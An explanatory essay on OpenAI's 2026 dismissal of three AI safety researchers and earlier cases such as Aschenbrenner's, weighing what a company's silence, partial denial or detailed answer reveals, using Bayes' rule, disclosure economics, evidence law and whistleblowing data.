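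Balesni has suggested a less sinister explanation, writing after the Journal's account appeared that part of him wished it was "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep". OpenAI did have reason to fear insiders. UA.News' *OpenAI employees warned of security gaps for years* reports that on October 13 the US Department of Justice announced the arrest of an OpenAI engineer on charges of hiding a recording device in an executive meeting room. Nothing links the engineer to the three researchers, but a company worried about espionage might overreact to deleted messages regardless of what its staff thought about safety. In that case, the dismissals would be unjust, but OpenAI would have given its real reason for them.

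The published evidence gives good grounds to criticise how OpenAI dismissed the researchers, but it can't establish why they were dismissed. Wang's case is the hardest to reconcile with the company's explanation, and the leak is the strongest point in the company's favour.

### Ryan Beiermeister's dismissal

OpenAI had faced a similar accusation in January 2026, when it dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, the safety executive who had opposed its planned "adult mode". Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) write in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that OpenAI dismissed her within weeks of her objecting to the launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to anything she had raised and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies.

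Beiermeister's case resembles the later case of Korbak and Balesni in its timing and in OpenAI's insistence that her warnings played no part, but the stated reasons are very different. Beiermeister was accused of discriminating against a colleague, which had nothing to do with her safety work, and the accusation is specific enough for her to deny outright. An investigator could interview the colleague and any witnesses, and compare Beiermeister's punishment with that of other managers accused of discrimination. Korbak and Balesni lost their jobs over conversations that were part of their safety work, so people could agree on what they said and still disagree about whether it was misconduct.

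The reason a company gives for a dismissal can be specific and still be false, and a company that wanted to remove a critic might well choose an accusation that would embarrass her. But it would be unfair to her colleague to assume that his complaint was false because she had opposed a controversial product. Sayidali and colleagues, who favour stronger whistleblower laws, do not claim to know the real reason. They argue that hardly anyone could prove that her dismissal was retaliation, and that other employees will notice this.

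### Disputes at other companies

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and has not accused the company of forcing him out, though his departure is sometimes mentioned together with the OpenAI dismissals. He has since said that he is unsure he was right to leave and might return to an AI company, according to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*. His case therefore can't show how Anthropic would treat a critic it wanted to be rid of. Evan Hubinger's case is more informative because he kept his job after publicly agreeing with much of Coxon's warning, but he was only expressing an opinion, and nobody accused him of mishandling confidential information.

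A lack of public disputes at a company is also weak evidence that it treats critics well. Employees may leave quietly because they need a reference or cannot afford a lawsuit, and the company has no reason to publicise the matter. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published their whistleblowing policies when reviewers last checked, so outsiders would find it hard to tell whether an employee dismissed there had used the reporting channels correctly.

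## What it means when leaders do not deny an allegation

Outsiders who can't see a company's records often judge an allegation by how its leaders respond. If nobody senior says the claim is false, many people conclude that it is probably true. This is an argument from silence, and it has four premises:

1. The company's leaders know whether the allegation is true.
2. They have heard it.
3. If it is false, it harms them or the company.
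4. Denying it would cost them little.

If all four premises hold, leaders would have denied a false allegation, so their silence suggests that it is true. This reasoning works well in ordinary life. If someone accused to their face of taking a colleague's laptop looks at the floor and says nothing, that is real evidence against them. The reasoning works less well for companies, because any of the premises can be false.

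### Why an innocent company might say nothing

Leaders often know less about their own company than outsiders assume. In early July 2026, OpenAI's leaders did not know that its agents had been using a message board, although one of the company's teams had seen it in May. Allegations about motive are even harder for leaders to assess. A chief executive who approved a dismissal on a manager's recommendation may not know whether the manager was retaliating. An honest leader in that position should not deny the claim until someone has investigated it, which can take weeks.

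Leaders may also not deny an allegation because they haven't heard it. Critics accuse the large AI companies of something almost every day, in open letters, podcasts and posts on X. A journalist's request for comment alerts the press office to a claim, but the press office might not tell the chief executive.

A false claim may do little harm if few people read it, and a denial can give journalists a reason to write a second story. *Silence Speaks Volumes* (Ferrin, Kim and colleagues, 2007) describes research by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues, who found that people tend to believe a statement as they take it in, and reject it only afterwards, if they have the time and motivation to think about it. This helps explain why companies fear spreading a claim, since a denial that repeats the accusation may lead people who had never heard it to believe it.

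The assumption that a company can easily deny an allegation is the one most likely to be wrong in a dispute over a dismissal, because privacy and legal caution can both stop the company from rebutting a former employee's story. Ferrin and colleagues add that people sometimes keep quiet because an official investigation has begun or might begin, or to avoid implicating a colleague.

Even an honest company can have good reason to refuse to comment on a whole class of questions. If it denied every false rumour, journalists would soon infer that the rumours it refused to comment on were true. Refusing to comment on any of them prevents this inference, but only if the company keeps to the policy. OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private, yet it publicly accused three safety researchers of a breach of trust, so its silence about another employee is harder to attribute to policy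 alone.

Leaders may also be silent because they do not have a response ready. A company that has not denied an allegation by Friday may deny it in detail on Monday, once the people who know the facts have agreed on a statement.

Innocent companies are often silent too, so silence is weaker evidence of guilt, though this does not make the allegation itself less likely to be true. Guilty companies can also lie instead of staying silent. Silence is the strongest evidence when it comes from people who would deny a false charge but would be unwilling to deny a true one.

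### Admission by silence in American courts

American courts have a rule for deciding when silence counts as agreement. They normally exclude hearsay, which is a statement made outside court and offered as proof of what it asserts. But Federal Rule of Evidence 801(d)(2)(B), as reprinted by Open Casebook, lets a litigant use such a statement against an opponent who "manifested that it adopted or believed to be true" what the statement asserted. The rule belongs to a group that applies to companies as well as individuals, according to teaching notes from Indiana University.

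A party can adopt someone else's statement by its actions, or by failing to deny or correct the statement when it would have been natural to do so. As an example of adoption by action, a legal treatise on vLex cites a malpractice case against the Cleveland Clinic in which the court admitted three scientific papers because the defendants had used them to train their staff. Smith's *Hearsay Exceptions* describes both forms of adoption in North Carolina's version of the rule, under which silence counts only "in circumstances that call for a response".

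In a note printed with the federal rule in the U.S. Code (2013), the drafting committee explained the theory that a person would protest an untrue statement made in their presence. A judge has to decide each case by "probable human behavior". The person must ordinarily have known what the statement said, though the committee mentioned an exception for someone who has vouched in advance for whatever another person says.

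In civil cases, the committee thought the results had generally been satisfactory. It had more doubts about criminal cases, where it called the inference from silence "a fairly weak one". A suspect may keep quiet on a lawyer's advice, or because anything they say could be used against them. The committee also worried that evidence would be unusually easy to manufacture, since an accuser need only make a charge and record that the suspect did not answer. It wrote no special provision for criminal cases because it thought recent Supreme Court decisions on police questioning had resolved these difficulties.

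Suppose an engineer tells the head of safety in a small meeting that the team skipped a required test, and the head of safety moves on to the next item. A court might well let a jury hear about that, since almost anyone in the room would have objected if the engineer had been wrong. A court is much less likely to admit a leader's silence about an accusation on X. The accusation was not made in the leader's presence, the leader may not have read it, and most executives ignore most of what strangers write about them online. People could also manufacture evidence by posting an accusation and announcing the next day that the company has not denied it.

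The rule settles only whether the jury may hear about the silence. The jury can still decide that it means nothing.

### Assuming the worst of those who withhold facts

Economists have a much stronger version of the argument, in which anyone who withholds a fact reveals that it is bad. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a seller of apples in closed boxes. Buyers can see that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples and know the seller has counted them. The seller is not allowed to lie but can say as little as they like.

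If a seller says nothing about how many apples are in a box, a rational buyer concludes that it is empty. If it held three apples, the seller could have said "at least three" and charged more. If the seller says "at least six", the buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". Buyers therefore pay only for the smallest number of apples consistent with what the seller has said, so the seller does best by giving the exact number.

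Grossman's general model works the same way. The possible qualities of a product are q1, q2, q3 and so on, in increasing order of what buyers would pay. The seller may announce any set of qualities that includes the true one. Suppose the announcement is "q3, q6 or q7". A seller with q7 could have got a better price by announcing q7 alone, so the buyers rule it out. They rule out q6 for the same reason, and are left with q3. This holds even if the seller has no competitors and will never see the buyers again.

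Milgrom (1981) reached the same result independently in *Good News and Bad News*, and economists now call it unravelling. Harbaugh and To (2005) write that the standard theory makes it necessary to disclose mediocre and even bad news, since otherwise people will assume the news is worse.

The result depends on strong assumptions. Lecture notes from Duke University (2025) list two, that one party always has the information and everyone knows this, and that disclosing it costs nothing. Grossman also assumes that anyone can check the seller's statement afterwards for free. He gives a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world as an example of a statement that can't be checked this way, whereas a diamond's weight easily can. Where checking is free, a seller who will not guarantee a claim might as well have said nothing. By that standard, a company that responds to an allegation by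 saying it takes safety seriously has not answered it.

Some disputes at AI companies come close to meeting these conditions. A company knows whether it has a whistleblowing policy, everyone knows that it knows, and it could easily publish the document. The AI Whistleblower Initiative used much the same logic when it guessed that companies with unpublished policies are unlikely to have stronger ones than OpenAI's. The argument also works fairly well for whether a company ran a particular safety test, unless the answer would help an attacker.

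Hardly any of the conditions hold when the allegation is about why someone was dismissed. The leaders may not know the manager's real motive, can't easily prove it, and may expose the company to a lawsuit by discussing it. Similarly, if buyers thought that apple sellers sometimes lost count, or had to pay a lawyer to approve each label, they could no longer be sure that an unlabelled box was empty. They would have to consider how often sellers left full boxes unlabelled.

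### How people react to a refusal to answer

Ferrin and colleagues tested how silence affects trust by showing a filmed job interview to 102 graduate business students, who were asked to imagine hiring a senior tax accountant. Near the end, the recruiter told the candidate that people at her previous firm had accused her of filing an incorrect tax return. In half the versions, she was accused of doing it on purpose to understate a client's income, and in the other half, of doing it because she did not know the tax rules well enough. The candidate then apologised, denied it, or declined to say whether it was true, explaining that the details should stay between her and her old firm.

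When the accusation was dishonesty, the students rated her integrity at 4.41 on average if she denied it, 3.57 if she declined to answer and 2.22 if she apologised. Their willingness to hire her averaged 4.29 after a denial, 3.29 after a refusal to answer and 3.06 after an apology. When the accusation was incompetence, they were most willing to hire her after an apology (4.47), and less willing after a refusal to answer (3.89) or a denial (3.94). Only 16 to 18 students saw each version, so the small differences mean little. In a pilot study with other students, the unproven accusation of dishonesty cut her integrity rating from 4.93 to 2.93 before she responded.

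The experiment measured how listeners judge silence, not whether silent people are guilty. It supports the premise that an unanswered accusation harms the accused, which gives an innocent company a reason to respond. But the denial restored some trust without supporting evidence, so a guilty company could benefit just as much. If both innocent and guilty companies deny accusations of dishonesty for this reason, the public will learn little from either a denial or silence.

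### Putting numbers on silence

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows what the strength of the argument depends on. It is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A claim with a 50% chance of being true has odds of 1, and one with a 75% chance has odds of 3. For silence, the rule is:

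odds after the silence = odds before × (probability of silence if the claim is true ÷ probability of silence if it is false)

Suppose someone initially thinks an allegation is as likely to be true as false, and the company says nothing. The probabilities below are invented for three imaginary companies.

| Company | Silent if the claim is true | Silent if it is false | Ratio | Belief after silence | Belief after a denial |
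|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost never comments | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| Denies half of all false claims | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 62% | 29% |
| Denies nearly all false claims | 0.6 | 0.1 | 6 | 86% | 31% |

The company that almost never comments would probably have stayed silent whether or not the claim was true, so its silence doesn't change the odds. For the company that denies half of all false claims, silence raises the odds that the claim is true from 1 to 1.6, a probability of 1.6 ÷ 2.6, or about 62%. For the company that denies nearly all false claims, the odds rise to 6, or about 86%. This company is less likely than the other two to stay silent about a true claim, but its silence is the strongest evidence because it would rarely stay silent about a false one.

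How likely an allegation is after a company stays silent also depends on how likely it seemed before. If an allegation seemed only 10% likely, perhaps because it was outlandish or came from someone with a grudge, silence from the three companies in the table would leave it at 10%, raise it to 15% or raise it to 40%, so it would still be more likely false than true in every case.

The last column rests on the assumption that a company either stays silent or denies the allegation. Under that assumption, if silence makes the allegation more likely to be true, a denial must make it less likely, which people often overlook. A critic who treats silence as a confession but dismisses a denial as what the company would say anyway has made up their mind in advance.

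Nobody has measured these probabilities for any AI company, but the formula shows that it is useful to ask how often the company in question leaves *false* claims of this kind unanswered. Several silences may also amount to only one piece of evidence, as when five journalists get no reply because the press office decided once not to discuss the matter.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal

Leopold Aschenbrenner's case shows how quickly an argument from silence can go out of date. He was on OpenAI's superalignment team, which the company set up in July 2023 to work out how to control AI far more capable than people. In April 2024 The Information reported, citing one person with knowledge of the matter, that OpenAI had dismissed him and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information. It was not clear what they had leaked. *OpenAI reportedly fires two staff for information leaks* (Hemmadi,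 2024) reports that OpenAI did not immediately respond when another publication asked about it.

Aschenbrenner gave his side that June in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said the supposed leak was a document of his own ideas about the safety and security measures OpenAI would need on the way to artificial general intelligence. He had sent it to three outside researchers for comments, which he said employees did all the time, and had first removed a reference to a future computing cluster. When he asked what in the document was confidential, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence by 2027 or 2028. He did not think this was a secret, because the company had publicly given his team a four-year planning horizon.

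He also said that a security memo had contributed to his dismissal. In the memo, which he wrote in 2023, he called OpenAI's protection against foreign spies "egregiously insufficient". After a major security incident a few weeks later, he sent it to a couple of board members, and HR gave him an official warning for doing so. Before OpenAI dismissed him, a lawyer questioned him about his views on AI and whether he and his team were loyal to the company. When the company dismissed him, he said, it told him that the memo was why this was "a firing and not a warning".

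Aschenbrenner said he had not always been diplomatic. He said OpenAI had also accused him of being unforthcoming, because he could not at first remember whom he had sent the document to. He thought it would have been reasonable for the company to part with him openly over their disagreements.

OpenAI did not respond to a request for comment on Aschenbrenner's interview, according to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. More than a week after the interview came out, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that he had not seen any denials of Aschenbrenner's claims. Mowshowitz reminded readers that they had heard only one side, and he made his harshest conclusions conditional on Aschenbrenner telling the truth. His remark about the lack of denials was accurate, but readers could easily take it as a sign that OpenAI had no answer.

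The silence at that point was some evidence for his claim, because OpenAI's leaders presumably knew why they had dismissed him, the press office had heard the claim, and the claim was damaging. But he described his dismissal about two and a half hours into an interview of more than four hours, and a company has good legal reasons not to argue in public with someone it has just dismissed. OpenAI was probably closer to the middle row of the table than the bottom one.

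#### The answer in July

OpenAI answered about a month after the interview, in a New York Times article of July 4, 2024, which revealed that a hacker had got into the company's internal messaging system early in 2023. The Star reprinted the article as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). In it, OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois said that the company appreciated the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised, and that "this did not lead to his separation". She added that OpenAI disagreed with many of the claims he had since made about its work.

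Mowshowitz's remark that OpenAI had not denied the claim was true when he wrote it, but not after July 4. Anyone who repeated it after that date as evidence against the company was relying on outdated information.

A late denial is new evidence and should change the estimate again. Suppose the silence in June had raised someone's belief from 50% to 62%, as in the middle row of the table. Suppose also that a company that has been silent for a month later denies a false claim half the time and a true claim a quarter of the time. After a denial, the odds that the claim is true fall from 1.6 to 0.8, and belief drops to about 44%. With other numbers the denial might count for less, especially if the delay had given the company time to prepare a false story. The delay in this case has a more ordinary explanation, which is that OpenAI ignored a newsletter but answered a major newspaper that was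 about to publish an article on its security.

Bourgeois's denial was also narrower than it looks. Aschenbrenner said that leaders objected to his taking his concerns to the board, but did not say that they objected to the concerns themselves. When Patel pressed him, he said that the resulting warning had turned a later offence into grounds for dismissal. Bourgeois's statement and most of his account could both be true if OpenAI believed that the concerns were welcome, that sending them to the board was misconduct and that the leak was the reason for the dismissal. Bourgeois's published remarks do not mention the official warning, the questions about loyalty or what was secret in the document.

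Part of OpenAI's answer may have been about the wrong incident. In a longer version of the statement quoted by CryptoSlate, Bourgeois disputed how Aschenbrenner had described the company's security, "notably this incident", which she said OpenAI had dealt with and reported to its board before he joined. OpenAI told staff about the messaging breach in April 2023 and also informed the board, according to Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024). But the incident Aschenbrenner described to Patel came a few weeks after a memo he wrote as an employee, so it was probably a different one. According to a footnote, an earlier version of Patel's transcript linked to the wrong incident, which may have added to the confusion.

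The lack of detail also hurt Aschenbrenner. Fortune (2024), citing The Information, described the accusation as leaking to journalists. That is much worse than showing a planning document to three researchers, and a precise statement from OpenAI would have made clear which it meant.

Outsiders still can't tell whose account is right. An internal record of the dismissal meeting would be much better evidence than the month of silence or the sentence that ended it.

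### Denying one part of an allegation

Companies more often answer part of an allegation than none of it. Readers may then infer that the unanswered part is true, as they might if the company had said nothing. Some innocent explanations for silence no longer apply, because the leaders have clearly heard the allegation and chosen to comment. But they may have been asked about only one part, or be free to discuss only some of it.

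Sam Altman's apology in May 2024 is a case where it would have been right to infer that an undenied allegation was true. Vox had revealed OpenAI's threat to former employees' vested equity and its lifelong ban on criticising the company. Altman wrote at length about the equity but mentioned the ban only to say that refusing to accept it would not cost anyone their shares. Futurism pointed out the omission at the time and asked whether former employees were now free to speak. It added that a longer statement from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, which Altman also signed, did not answer the question either.

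OpenAI's own documents soon confirmed that the ban was real, but the company began releasing people from it a few days after Altman's post. The omission in the post was evidence of what the papers contained, but much weaker evidence of whether OpenAI would keep enforcing the ban.

In October 2026, by contrast, OpenAI immediately denied that safety concerns were the motive for firing three employees but gave no details of the alleged misconduct, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *OpenAI feuert drei Mitarbeiter nach KI-Enthüllungen*, a German news agency report of October 2. OpenAI went further in its October 9 statement, which ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) reproduces in full: "We have not and do not terminate any of our employees for raising concerns."

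That is a strong claim, because one proven counterexample from any year would disprove it. Aschenbrenner's dismissal might be one, if his account is accurate and taking a memo to the board counts as raising concerns.

OpenAI's leaders have denied retaliating against the three, but their denial is weak evidence by itself. Understanding AI points out that a company that had punished people for speaking up would have strong incentives not to admit it. If OpenAI would almost certainly have denied the motive whether or not it was guilty, the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is close to 1, and the denial should barely change what anyone believes. For the same reason, critics cannot treat the denial as a sign of guilt.

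Readers can draw opposite conclusions from the missing facts. By Grossman's reasoning, a company with a damning fact about the researchers would have published it, so the misconduct was probably minor. Many other readers will have taken "significant breach of trust" to mean that it was serious. Grossman's argument is stronger, but it assumes that the company could easily disclose what it knew. Mowshowitz, who mostly sides with the researchers, accepts that OpenAI might have legal, ethical and practical reasons for not explaining itself even if its grounds were good. Describing the information that someone mishandled could also reveal it.

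Mowshowitz also suggests that the Aschenbrenner case may have influenced OpenAI's behaviour in 2026. Aschenbrenner says the company told him explicitly why it dismissed him, and he repeated the reason in public, which made the company look worse. A firm that had learned from this would tell the next people less. That would explain OpenAI's vagueness without showing whether it had anything to hide.

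The argument from silence would apply to the researchers too. The Wall Street Journal broke the story on October 1, naming them and reporting the allegation that they had shared confidential information, and they did not comment at first. By October 7, someone who thinks that people promptly deny false accusations would have had to conclude that the three were probably guilty. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports that they published their accounts on October 8, and that Balesni denied leaking the company's intellectual property. A week is not long for people who have just lost their jobs and are writing a careful letter together, and a company investigating a complicated complaint may need at least as long.

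### When a leader personally denies a specific claim

A denial is stronger evidence if a guilty person would be reluctant to make it. Spokespeople usually repeat what colleagues have told them. Liz Bourgeois may never have seen Aschenbrenner's personnel file, and she may have believed her statement even if it was false. A general statement, such as that the company does not tolerate retaliation, is even safer to make because hardly any document could prove it wrong.

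A leader who says "I read the memo, and I did not discuss it with anyone who decided on the dismissal" takes a much larger risk than one who answers vaguely. The leader is describing their own actions, so they can't easily blame a bad briefing if the statement is false. One email or one former colleague's testimony could show that they lied. Some guilty leaders will therefore give a vaguer answer.

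Suppose, using invented numbers, that a leader would make such a statement 80% of the time if the allegation was false and 30% if it was true. The statement would then lower belief in the allegation from 50% to about 27%. If a spokesperson would issue a general denial 95% of the time when the allegation was false and 90% when it was true, that denial would lower belief from 50% to only about 49%.

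The weight of a leader's response depends on what the speaker knows and has at stake, and seniority is only a rough guide to either. A named manager who was present when the company made the decision may be a better witness than a chief executive who read a summary. OpenAI's statement of October 9, 2026 came from its "research leaders", some of whom may well have known all the facts, but nobody signed it, so no particular person will have lied in their own name if it turns out to be false.

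A leader's specific denial can still be false. Leaders forget things, and some sign papers they have not read. They may also have more to lose than anyone else from admitting the truth, and may expect that the records will never come out. Altman's apology contained the most informative kind of denial, a first-person statement about his own knowledge. He wrote that he had not known about the threat to employees' equity. Soon afterwards, Vox published documents with his signature. They don't prove that he lied, but they gave people who had believed him because he spoke for himself reason to be less sure.

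## What makes a company's answer believable

OpenAI states in its reporting policy that it "does not tolerate Retaliation for raising concerns in good faith". A company that punished its critics would publish the same sentence, because leaving it out would alarm its staff. Employees can hold the company to this promise, but they can't use it to judge whether the company punishes critics.

Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI's strong agreement with the recommendations of the three safety researchers it had fired could not reassure the remaining staff, because no AI company would announce that it opposed open discussion. He thinks only "costly or otherwise credible signals" could do so.

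### Why the cost must depend on the truth

An expensive answer is not automatically a believable one. An advertising campaign about safety costs the same whether or not a company punishes critics, so either kind of company could run it. An answer separates the two only if it would cost more to give falsely. If public trust in the answer is worth an amount B to the company, the condition is:

cost of the answer if it is true < B < cost of the answer if it is false

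Suppose a company would gain $10 million if the public trusted its explanation of a dismissal (all figures here are invented). A detailed written explanation might cost an honest company $1 million in legal fees and risk. The same letter might cost a company whose stated reason was a pretext $30 million, because its own emails could contradict the letter in court. Only the honest company would gain from writing it. But if the dishonest company were confident that the emails would never come out, its expected cost might fall to $5 million. Both companies would then write the letter, and the public couldn't use it to tell which one was honest.

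When a company's answer is believable, it is usually because someone can check it later. An honest company may decide that a full answer isn't worth the trouble, so refusing to give one doesn't show that the allegation is true.

### Written reasons

The simplest remedy is a letter telling the dismissed person which rule they broke, what information was involved, when the breach happened, and who made the decision. The employee could then answer the charge, and a court could compare the letter with the company's later statements. Tomek Korbak, one of the three researchers, wrote that OpenAI gave him its reason verbally and that "nothing was put in writing", according to KJZZ.

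A company can get around this remedy by writing a vague letter. "You violated our policy on sensitive information" could describe selling secrets or leaving a laptop open. A company can also cite a real but trivial offence that it usually ignores. A detailed letter therefore protects better against invented offences than against selective punishment. To address selective punishment, the company would have to explain how it treated others who did the same thing, which it could do without naming them.

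### Releasing both sides from confidentiality

Confidentiality may prevent a dismissed employee from showing such a letter to anyone. The company could release the employee from confidentiality about the dispute, and the employee could let the company discuss their case. Each side could then publish its letters, messages and meeting notes. A company that had used a pretext for the dismissal would be taking a serious risk, because it could no longer control which parts of the story came out.

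The employee's response to the offer would also matter, because outsiders have a reason to doubt someone who complains of secrecy but won't let the employer speak, though a lawyer may have advised the refusal. OpenAI has cited privacy as its reason for saying so little about the October dismissals. If the three researchers consented to publication, only other people's privacy would justify saying so little.

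A company may release a former employee from only some of his promises. In 2024 OpenAI released one from his promise not to criticise it, but not from his promise to keep the agreement secret. Any release would also have to exclude real trade secrets, and a company could claim that the decisive facts are trade secrets. A neutral person who had seen the documents could settle disputes over such claims.

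### An independent investigation

An outside investigator can see both sides' evidence and compare the case with others. An outside investigation may be the most convincing remedy because the company risks an embarrassing public finding. But it also leaves the most room for manipulation, because the company usually chooses the investigator, sets the question and decides how much to publish.

OpenAI's inquiry into the events of November 2023, when its board tried to remove Sam Altman, shows how an investigation's design affects whether its findings are believable. The inquiry found that his conduct "did not mandate removal". Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* cites a Washington Post report that employees had no way to give the investigators information confidentially. Altman was chief executive again by then, so anyone with damaging evidence had reason to withhold it. The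 finding may be right, but the investigators were poorly placed to hear from people who feared him.

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* considers a related kind of inquiry, into whether a company follows its own safety rules. The paper notes that staff sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have kept from senior managers, but may also censor themselves. Its options for publication range from nothing, to an acknowledgement that a review took place, to a detailed report with follow-up actions. In a dispute over a dismissal, an acknowledgement would be nearly worthless, because the company could make it even if the investigator had sided with the employee. The company should therefore promise, before it knows the result, to publish the findings.

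Redactions can also hide the important part of a report. According to The Wall Street Journal, METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share from a pilot review of OpenAI's safety systems. Some redactions are unavoidable, but the investigator should at least be free to object to them publicly, as METR can at Anthropic.

### Critics who keep their jobs

A company can also show that it tolerates dissent by continuing to employ people who criticise it openly. This is harder to fake than a statement because the company has to put up with the criticism for years.

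Jason Wolfe, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in September 2026 that AI was advancing at a "frankly terrifying pace", according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, later published video interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In one, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more. His colleague Mary Phuong encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because the company pays her. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* notes that Palisade found participants through its own contacts, that safety staff are over-represented, and that the only participant from Anthropic had already left the company.

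These examples mostly show that companies tolerate alarming opinions about AI in general. A much better example would be an employee who criticised a particular decision by their own company and was later promoted.

Such evidence can also go out of date. Until late September 2026, one of the best examples of OpenAI's tolerance was Korbak, who criticised the company publicly while working there. After dismissing him, OpenAI still cited its past support for the three researchers in voicing their views as a sign of good faith.

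A company could keep its famous critics and quietly sideline the rest. AIWI's *AI Companies*, an open call for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, quotes an anonymous insider who expected an official report to bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation". Mowshowitz holds that safety advocacy should, at worst, be neutral for a person's career. Only someone with access to personnel records could check whether a company meets that standard, by comparing critics' promotions and departures with those of similar colleagues.

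### Evidence on the chilling effect

A chilling effect occurs when employees stay silent because they fear being treated the way a colleague was. It is hard to measure because people who are afraid to talk to their managers may also be afraid to answer a survey.

Korbak told The Wall Street Journal that former colleagues had said they were now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to third parties. Jasmine Wang wrote that staff were hearing vague rumours meant to discredit the three. In their open letter, the researchers partly blamed how OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals. According to Engadget, they wrote that raising concerns and consulting outside experts had until then been "an integral part of working at OpenAI".

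This evidence is second-hand. The three have not said how many colleagues contacted them, they have a stake in the answer, and the people who stayed in touch were probably the most sympathetic. But a frightened employee would be unlikely to confirm the story by name. The fear could be real even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, because colleagues who don't know what the offence was can't be sure they won't commit it too.

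*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a Movchan Agency survey in which 82% of AI workers said they had stayed quiet in an internal meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because speaking felt professionally risky. More than half said this had happened more than once. Asked why, 42% mentioned fear of an industry blacklist and 40% mentioned fear of losing equity.

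The article's headline overstates the result by saying that 82% of AI workers "stay quiet on safety". The 82% would include someone who once let an exaggerated accuracy claim pass, even if they had reported every safety problem they saw. "AI workers" could also include many people outside the frontier companies, so the figure can't be used as an estimate for OpenAI or Anthropic.

The fear about equity is easy to understand. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) cites self-reported data in which the median pay for Anthropic engineers is about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity.

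Fear of reporting is also common elsewhere. In a survey of more than 1,000 Americans, a third said that fear of negative consequences would stop them from reporting misconduct, according to Outten & Golden's *National Survey Signals Workplace Ethics Are Near an Inflection Point* (2026). The law firm, which represents whistleblowers, commissioned the survey. The difference between the two figures shouldn't be attributed to AI companies, because keeping quiet in a meeting is much less serious than failing to report misconduct.

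A company can restrain speech without dismissing anyone. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo said that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had increasing influence over which research was appropriate to publish, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher believes company is "fairly close" to AGI*. The chilling effect he described therefore came partly from control over publication, not only from fear.

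AIWI and Coventry University have designed a survey that should be more relevant, because it is open only to staff at six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. AIWI says it will screen out impostors by asking about details only insiders would know. Every question is optional, and participants don't have to name their employer, which protects them but makes it harder to compare companies. Participants also volunteer, so people with grievances may be over-represented. A survey would have to compare OpenAI staff before and after the October dismissals to show that the dismissals silenced anyone.

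There is also evidence of staff speaking up. The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) describes employees at four companies gathering in encrypted chats and at private dinners after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, with some urging executives to pause development. That was before OpenAI dismissed the three researchers. More than two dozen people talked to Axios for its November article, so the dismissals did not silence everyone. But if fear leads employees to speak anonymously to journalists instead of openly to managers, the company loses its chance to fix the problem before journalists hear about it.

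### Figures on reports received and acted on

Companies could also publish how many reports they receive, what they change in response and what happens to the people who make them. AIWI says no major AI company does so. It cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, 54% of which published statistics on whistleblowing cases, usually in their annual reports. Anthropic once informally gave METR some information about how much staff used its reporting system. AIWI argues that regular reporting would be a strong signal.

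Such figures would be more informative than the policies, which describe how a system should work. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* scored companies' policies against ISO 37002, an international standard for whistleblowing systems. OpenAI scored 3.56, Anthropic and Meta 2.44, xAI 2.32 and Google DeepMind 1.54, compared with 8.35 for the standard. OpenAI has since expanded its policy, but even a perfect score would not show whether anyone dared to use the hotline.

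The number of reports is easy to misread, because a low number may mean either that little goes wrong or that nobody trusts the system. A company can also lower the number by classifying reports as ordinary discussions, and OpenAI's policy already steers most safety concerns into such discussions. The share of people who leave within a year of making a report would be more revealing, especially compared with the rate for other staff. But if only four people made reports and one left, the 25% rate would mean very little, and colleagues might work out who that person was.

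The best evidence on how to interpret the number of internal reports comes from a 2020 study by Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch. They compared the volume of reports at more than 1,000 publicly traded US companies, nearly two million reports in all, with the companies' later legal troubles. According to AIWI's summary, companies with more internal reports had fewer and smaller government fines and material lawsuits. The opposite would be more likely if a large number of reports mainly reflected widespread misconduct. The result suggests that a large number of reports is often a sign that employees trust the hotline.

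The study shows an association, so it can't establish that the reports prevented the fines. Well-run companies may both encourage reports and break fewer laws. It is also uncertain how far the result applies to AI companies, because fines and lawsuits measure problems that have already reached a regulator or a court, while a safety researcher may be warning about a launch that is legal but could cause harm years later. A frontier company could receive many hotline reports about harassment and expenses fraud while its engineers said nothing about a dangerous model, so its figures would have to count safety concerns separately to be useful.

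Other studies have the same limitation. A survey by EQS, which sells compliance software, asked more than 1,200 companies about misconduct. A third of those that had lost money to misconduct said whistleblowing channels had uncovered more than 80% of the damage. According to figures Ganz and Koch cite from other industries, whistleblowing reveals 40% of fraud and internal audits reveal 16.5%. Investigators can trace fraud through accounts once someone has pointed them to it, but people may still disagree about whether managers misjudged a model's danger even after an investigation.

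### The employer's case for saying less

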